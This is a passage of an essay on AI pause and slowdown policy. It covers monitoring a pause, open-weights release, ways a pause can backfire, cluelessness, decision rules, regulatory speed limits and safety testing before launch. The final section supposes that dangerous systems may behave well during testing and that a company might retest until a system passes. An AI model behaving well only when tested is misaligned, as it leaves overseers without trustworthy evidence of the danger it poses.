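The 32 percent probability is also only enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require monitoring about six times as intensive, which would cost more than the agreement is worth in the example. Limiting chip growth would help with this problem and with Forethought's dry tinder, because a secret program would progress more slowly.

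### Whom withholding delays

A company can also slow the spread of AI by withholding a finished model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the decision to release *open weights*, which anyone can download and run. Withholding delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. Well-funded attackers may be able to steal a model or build a substitute, while a small hospital trying to protect its computers has to wait.

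In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after an average of 12.6 months, and defenders after 17.1 months. Withholding therefore gives attackers an average head start of about four and a half months. Within a year, about 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have found a substitute. Immediate release gives access to the other 39 percent of attackers and the other 50 percent of defenders.

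But releasing a model also helps opportunistic criminals, who might otherwise have no access. They could do enough harm to outweigh the gain for defenders, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Each of Commey's four release policies is best under some assumptions, so comparing waiting times isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

One compromise is to give selected defenders early access, which works only if they install protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need six months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate, a three-month early-access period succeeds about 35 percent of the time and a one-year period about 64 percent. A longer period could raise this to at most 68 percent, because some attackers will find a substitute first. Helping defenders act faster would then be more useful than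 extending the period.

### How pauses can backfire

Bostrom's 2026 paper on launch dates lists many ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could go wrong. They fall into several groups:

- Bad timing: an early pause achieves little, so people refuse to support a later one that matters more. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to warnings. A temporary pause could also become permanent.
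- Poor design: companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk, military projects get an exemption, or chips and algorithms accumulate until the pause ends.
- Rivalry: research moves to secret projects or less careful countries. The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- Enforcement: governments build a system of control that makes the world more authoritarian.
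- Wider effects: a recession makes people more hostile to each other, activists become violent, or the AI industry pushes safety researchers aside. People also spend longer exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

The list doesn't show that pausing is worse than continuing, because it gives no probabilities and leaves out the ways racing can go wrong. Some of the dangers depend on details that people can change. Governments control nuclear material without running totalitarian states, and they could probably monitor large data centres too. Enforcement would become much more intrusive if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

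In his 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up capability research and another in which it improves safety research, risk evaluation and people's ability to restrain development. He argues for holding capabilities at a level where AI can greatly help with safety but can't yet overpower human control. This favours slowing down during the takeoff, when AI labour is most useful.

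Carlsmith's approach depends on such a level existing and on people recognizing it in time. If only AI that is already dangerous can solve the remaining safety problems, there may be no safe level at which to stop. The ability to stop would still be valuable if safety work fell behind, and governments have to build it before they know whether they will need it.

### Comparing three kinds of slowdown

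The simplest option is for a leading company to pause and use up its lead. This needs no treaty or new law, so it avoids many of the problems on Bostrom's list. But if the company is three months ahead, it can delay the world's first dangerous system by only about three months unless rivals slow down too. At Gan's fitted rate of safety progress, three months of research during a pause would lower that company's risk from 75 to about 66 percent. The world would gain less if a careless rival overtook the company.

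A national moratorium can last longer because it also stops domestic competitors, so the relevant lead is the country's lead over foreign developers. However, a moratorium needs enforcement and could push research abroad or into military projects. An international ban could last for years, but cheating and accumulated chips are bigger problems for it than for the other options.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries about authoritarian states, and he also thinks the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating. If the talks fail because China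 is determined to race, he thinks the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

Gan's figures show why this order matters. Suppose a 12-month national pause would certainly work and leave a 29 percent risk, while attempting a 24-month international pause would leave a 7 percent risk if it succeeded and an 80 percent risk if it failed. The international attempt is better only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of success. But if the US pauses during the talks and still gets the full benefit of its national pause if they fail, even a 30 percent chance of success lowers the average risk from 29 to about 22 percent.

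This calculation relies on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent. An agreement would then have to make the second country's AI safe as well, because delaying both countries equally would leave most of the danger.

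## Testing whether the verdict survives uncertainty

Changing one assumption in Gan's model raises the risk after a 24-month mutual pause from 7 to 79 percent. Many of Bostrom's best pauses end exactly at the point where he assumes safety research slows down. Such results may reflect the assumptions more than anything about AI. To test a verdict, an analyst has to change the inputs and see whether the preferred speed changes too.

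### Finding where the verdict flips

Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year would cut the risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, but deaths and lost time would lower the value of a good outcome by 1.5 percent. The expected value is 0.80 for a launch today and 0.82 × 0.985 = 0.808 for a launch in a year, so waiting is slightly better.

The *break-even value* of an input is the value at which the two options are equally good. If p is the risk today, g is the share of it that a year removes and c is the share of value lost by waiting, the options are equal when

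g = c(1 − p) / (p(1 − c))

| Input | Estimate | Waiting is better if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk today (p) | 20% | above 13.2% |
| Share of risk that a year removes (g) | 10% | above 6.1% |
| Value lost by waiting (c) | 1.5% | below 2.4% |

The next step is to compare each break-even value with the evidence. Demographers know how many people die each year, but nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes. The verdict here therefore depends mostly on whether g is above 6.1 percent.

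Varying one input at a time can make a verdict look more robust than it is. In this example, any one of the three estimates could be 20 percent less favourable to waiting without changing the answer. If all three are 20 percent less favourable, launching today becomes better, at 0.840 against 0.837. Showing the break-even value of one input for many combinations of the others is more informative. This table gives the smallest share of the risk that a year of waiting must remove to be worthwhile.

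| Risk today | 1% of value lost | 2% lost | 4% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 39% | 79% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent should wait a year even if safety research achieves very little. Someone who thinks it is 5 percent would need the research to be about 19 times as effective to justify the same wait.

The inputs may also be related, like the chance and the value of survival in MacAskill's example. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe. In the easy case, the risk is 10 percent and a year's delay removes a fifth of it. In the hard case, the risk is 50 percent and a year's delay removes a fiftieth. The delay then removes 1.5 percentage points of risk on average. An analyst who instead multiplied the average risk (30 percent) by the average share removed (11 percent) would get 3.3 points. If the delay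 loses 2.5 percent of the value, this mistake would lead the analyst to wrongly favor waiting.

A government can also choose whether errors in its estimates lead to more risk or more delay. Gan points out that rules on how labs divide their computing power fix the dates of development, so the risk rises if safety research turns out to be weak. A ceiling on the hazard keeps the danger fixed, so weak safety research lengthens the delay instead.

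### When nobody knows the sign

These tests cover only the effects a model includes. A one-year delay would also affect who governs in 2100, which wars happen and what people come to value, and those effects could matter more than everything in the model. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about the effects of our actions. To illustrate the first, suppose you help an old lady across the road. You both get home a little later, which delays other people by a few seconds and changes which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then partly a result of your decision. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the magnitude of their sum will on average be about 80 times that of a single effect.

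Helping an old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would, and the same is true of any other unforeseeable effect. These effects therefore cancel out in expected value, and you can decide based on the benefit to her. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons to think one option's long-run effects would be much better, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against this being good.

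A one-year delay in AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. It would change which children are born, but so would going ahead, and there is no reason to expect better children from either choice. The effects on power and safety don't cancel out, because the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical. A delay gives researchers and legislatures more time, but it also gives authoritarian governments time to catch up and lets chips accumulate.

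Being unable to weigh the arguments doesn't make the chances 50-50, because if we give every possibility an equal chance, the result depends on how we list them. The chance that a delay helps would be a half if we list only "helps" and "doesn't help", but a third if we list "helps", "harms" and "makes no difference".

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a delay makes the long-run future either 10 units better or 10 units worse, and the probability that it makes things better could reasonably be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. The expected value of the delay is then anywhere from −2 to +4. A little new evidence for delay might move the probability range to between 42 and 72 percent, but the expected value could still be positive or negative.

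*From Cluelessness to Clarity* recounts Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that someone who wants to do the most good impartially has no justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse, because neither is better in every reasonable view of the future.

One reply, which Greaves accepts may be right, is that people should settle on their best probabilities and act on them, however uncomfortable it feels. She also notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to go to war raises the same problem, yet few people think they have no reason to prefer one option in those cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates problems we understand well enough to trust a best guess from those on which we must suspend judgment. According to a forum post also called *Cluelessness*, the argument undermines only impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values,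 so people can still be guided by honesty or compassion.

On the other side, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that a forum competition for responses to the problem attracted 76 essays. The judges awarded three prizes, but not the largest, which was worth up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the outcome isn't strong evidence that his argument has no good answer.

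The reply about everyday decisions seems the most persuasive, because an argument that rules out nearly all impartial reasons for acting probably sets too high a standard for what counts as a reason. But cluelessness should still reduce confidence in verdicts that depend on small long-run effects. A delay that clearly reduced extinction risk by ten percentage points would be much easier to defend than one whose only benefit was slightly better politics in 2100.

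### Three rules that choose different speeds

People who can't agree on probabilities can disagree less about how to decide. The table shows the value of three invented options under two models of the world. *Regret* is how much worse an option turns out than the best option in the same model.

| Option | AI is easy to make safe | AI is hard to make safe | Average, if easy is 75% likely | Largest regret |
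|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 | **77.5** | 40 |
| Slow for ten years | 70 | 50 | 65 | **30** |
| Pause for a year, then fast | 95 | 15 | 75 | 35 |

*Averaging the models* favours the fast path. It uses all the available information but needs a weight for each model. If the easy model is less than 57 percent likely, the slow path has the higher average. The models also have to measure value in the same units. If one counts trillions of future people and the other counts only people now alive, the first model's larger numbers can decide the answer almost regardless of the weights.

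*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the slow path. The rule needs no probabilities, but this is also its main weakness, because it would favour the slow path even if AI were 99 percent likely to be easy to make safe. The choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a reckless race with no testing, worth 112 if AI is easy to make safe and 0 if it is hard. The race has the largest maximum regret, at 50, but adding it raises the slow path's regret in the easy case to 42, so the one-year pause now has the smallest maximum regret.

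*From Cluelessness to Clarity* suggests comparing only the worst case of each option. That comparison favours the slow path in this table, but the post finds a tie between pausing and continuing, since people could end up with misaligned AI either way.

*Keeping options open* favours the one-year pause, because people can still choose either speed afterwards. The table understates the value of doing so by assuming that they go fast whatever they learn. Suppose the pause reveals which model is right, and switching to the slow path in the hard case is worth 48. The average value of the pause rises to

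0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 48 = 83.25

The increase of 8.25 is the pause's *option value*, the benefit of being able to respond to new information. The pause now has the highest average, and its largest regret is only 5, so it is the best choice under all three rules.

### Two choices that may be hard to undo

Launching too early can cause extinction, which would remove every later option. A pause looks reversible by comparison, but Bostrom warns that people might extend it indefinitely.

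Bostrom suggests two ways the launch could be delayed endlessly. People may treat immediate dangers as far more important than distant ones, so each time the launch date arrives they choose to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Delay could also continue even if their preferences are consistent, provided the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick. They would personally do better by waiting a few decades, and by then others with the same interests would have replaced them. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, so Bostrom worries more about it happening under a single dominant country or an international body.

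If never building advanced AI is worth 20 on the table's scale, the informative pause beats the fast path only when its chance of becoming permanent is below about 9 percent. A lasting ban is less final than extinction because a later generation could repeal it. But the repeal would come too late for people who had died before it, so someone who counts only people alive today should take the danger of a lasting ban more seriously. Setting the pause to end on a fixed date unless governments renew it would reduce this danger, but it would also make it easier to end the pause too soon.

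### Launching when the tests look good

Most of Bostrom's models give a single best launch date, but in his safety-testing model the date depends on what people find out. The model begins when there is a system capable enough to launch. Nobody knows how dangerous it is, and the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent.

1. Safety work reduces the risk over time, by the same proportion whichever value is true.
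2. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. A system with a risk of r fails with probability r and otherwise passes.
3. They use the result to update the probabilities of the seven starting values.
4. They then decide whether to launch or keep working, taking into account what later tests might show.

At the rates of progress in Bostrom's two-phase model, the first two tests happen about two months and seven months into the pause.

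| | Average risk if every test passed | Average risk without tests | Average risk if every test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| After the second test | 13% | 32% | 56% |

Bostrom finds the best policy by reasoning backwards from the last possible date. Under this policy, people typically launch a system within a year or two if it starts out fairly safe, but wait longer if it starts out very dangerous, because it usually keeps failing tests. Tests can therefore shorten the wait or reduce the risk at launch, and in his results they always raise expected value. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so it is hard to distinguish them with only a few tests.

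### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Bostrom's model has one decision-maker who wants what is best for existing people. In practice, a company often makes the decision, and it may know more than the government and care less about harm to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should deal with such a company.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and the effect grows with its scale. The company can increase the scale but never reduce it. People learn about the technology by using it more and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It then sets that path as an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum that it changes as it learns more.

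Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever else the company knows, the limit gives society an expected payoff at least as high as if the regulator controlled the technology directly. No other system of taxes or limits can guarantee more. This is because the company is more willing than society to take risks, so it goes slower than the limit only when it has a reason that should worry society too.

For example, suppose that expanding a technology gives society +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, while the company gets +10 or −5. Expansion benefits society on average if the technology is more than two-thirds likely to be good, but the company wants to expand if that probability is above one-third. A regulator who thinks the technology is 70 percent likely to be good allows the expansion, for an expected gain to society of 1. If the company has private evidence that lowers the probability to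 20 percent, it holds back, which spares society an expected loss of 14.

If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. Companies therefore can't gain by betting that the government will back down. The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe.

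The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The regulator can enforce the limit, and there is no rival outside its reach.
- The company knows everything the regulator knows, and they start with the same beliefs about how likely the technology is to be good.
- The company is at least as willing to take risks as society. A company that feared lawsuits but gained little from success might go too slowly, and a maximum speed can't make it go faster.

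The theorem protects against uncertainty about the company, but the regulator can't use it to work out how likely AI is to be dangerous. If the regulator starts with badly mistaken beliefs, it will set the wrong limit. The guarantee also applies to the average outcome, so a catastrophe can still happen. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

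### When tests are weak or nobody acts on them

A policy that responds to evidence depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the tests in Bostrom's model miss half of the failures they should catch, perhaps because dangerous systems behave well during testing, the average risk after a system passes one test is 34 percent instead of 24 percent. People who trust the test will think the system is safer than it is and may launch too soon. In the payoff table, even if the review never raises a false alarm, it must detect at least 30 percent of the hard cases for a one-year pause to beat the fast path.

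Good tests don't help either unless decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results, which Bostrom calls crucial. A company under pressure might repeat a test until it gets the answer it wants. A system with a 50 percent risk has a 97 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, so a rule that requires only one pass would rarely stop it. Officials could also demand another test after every pass, which would make a temporary pause permanent. Governments can make both mistakes less likely by deciding before testing begins how many tests to run, which results would allow a launch, and who can overrule them.
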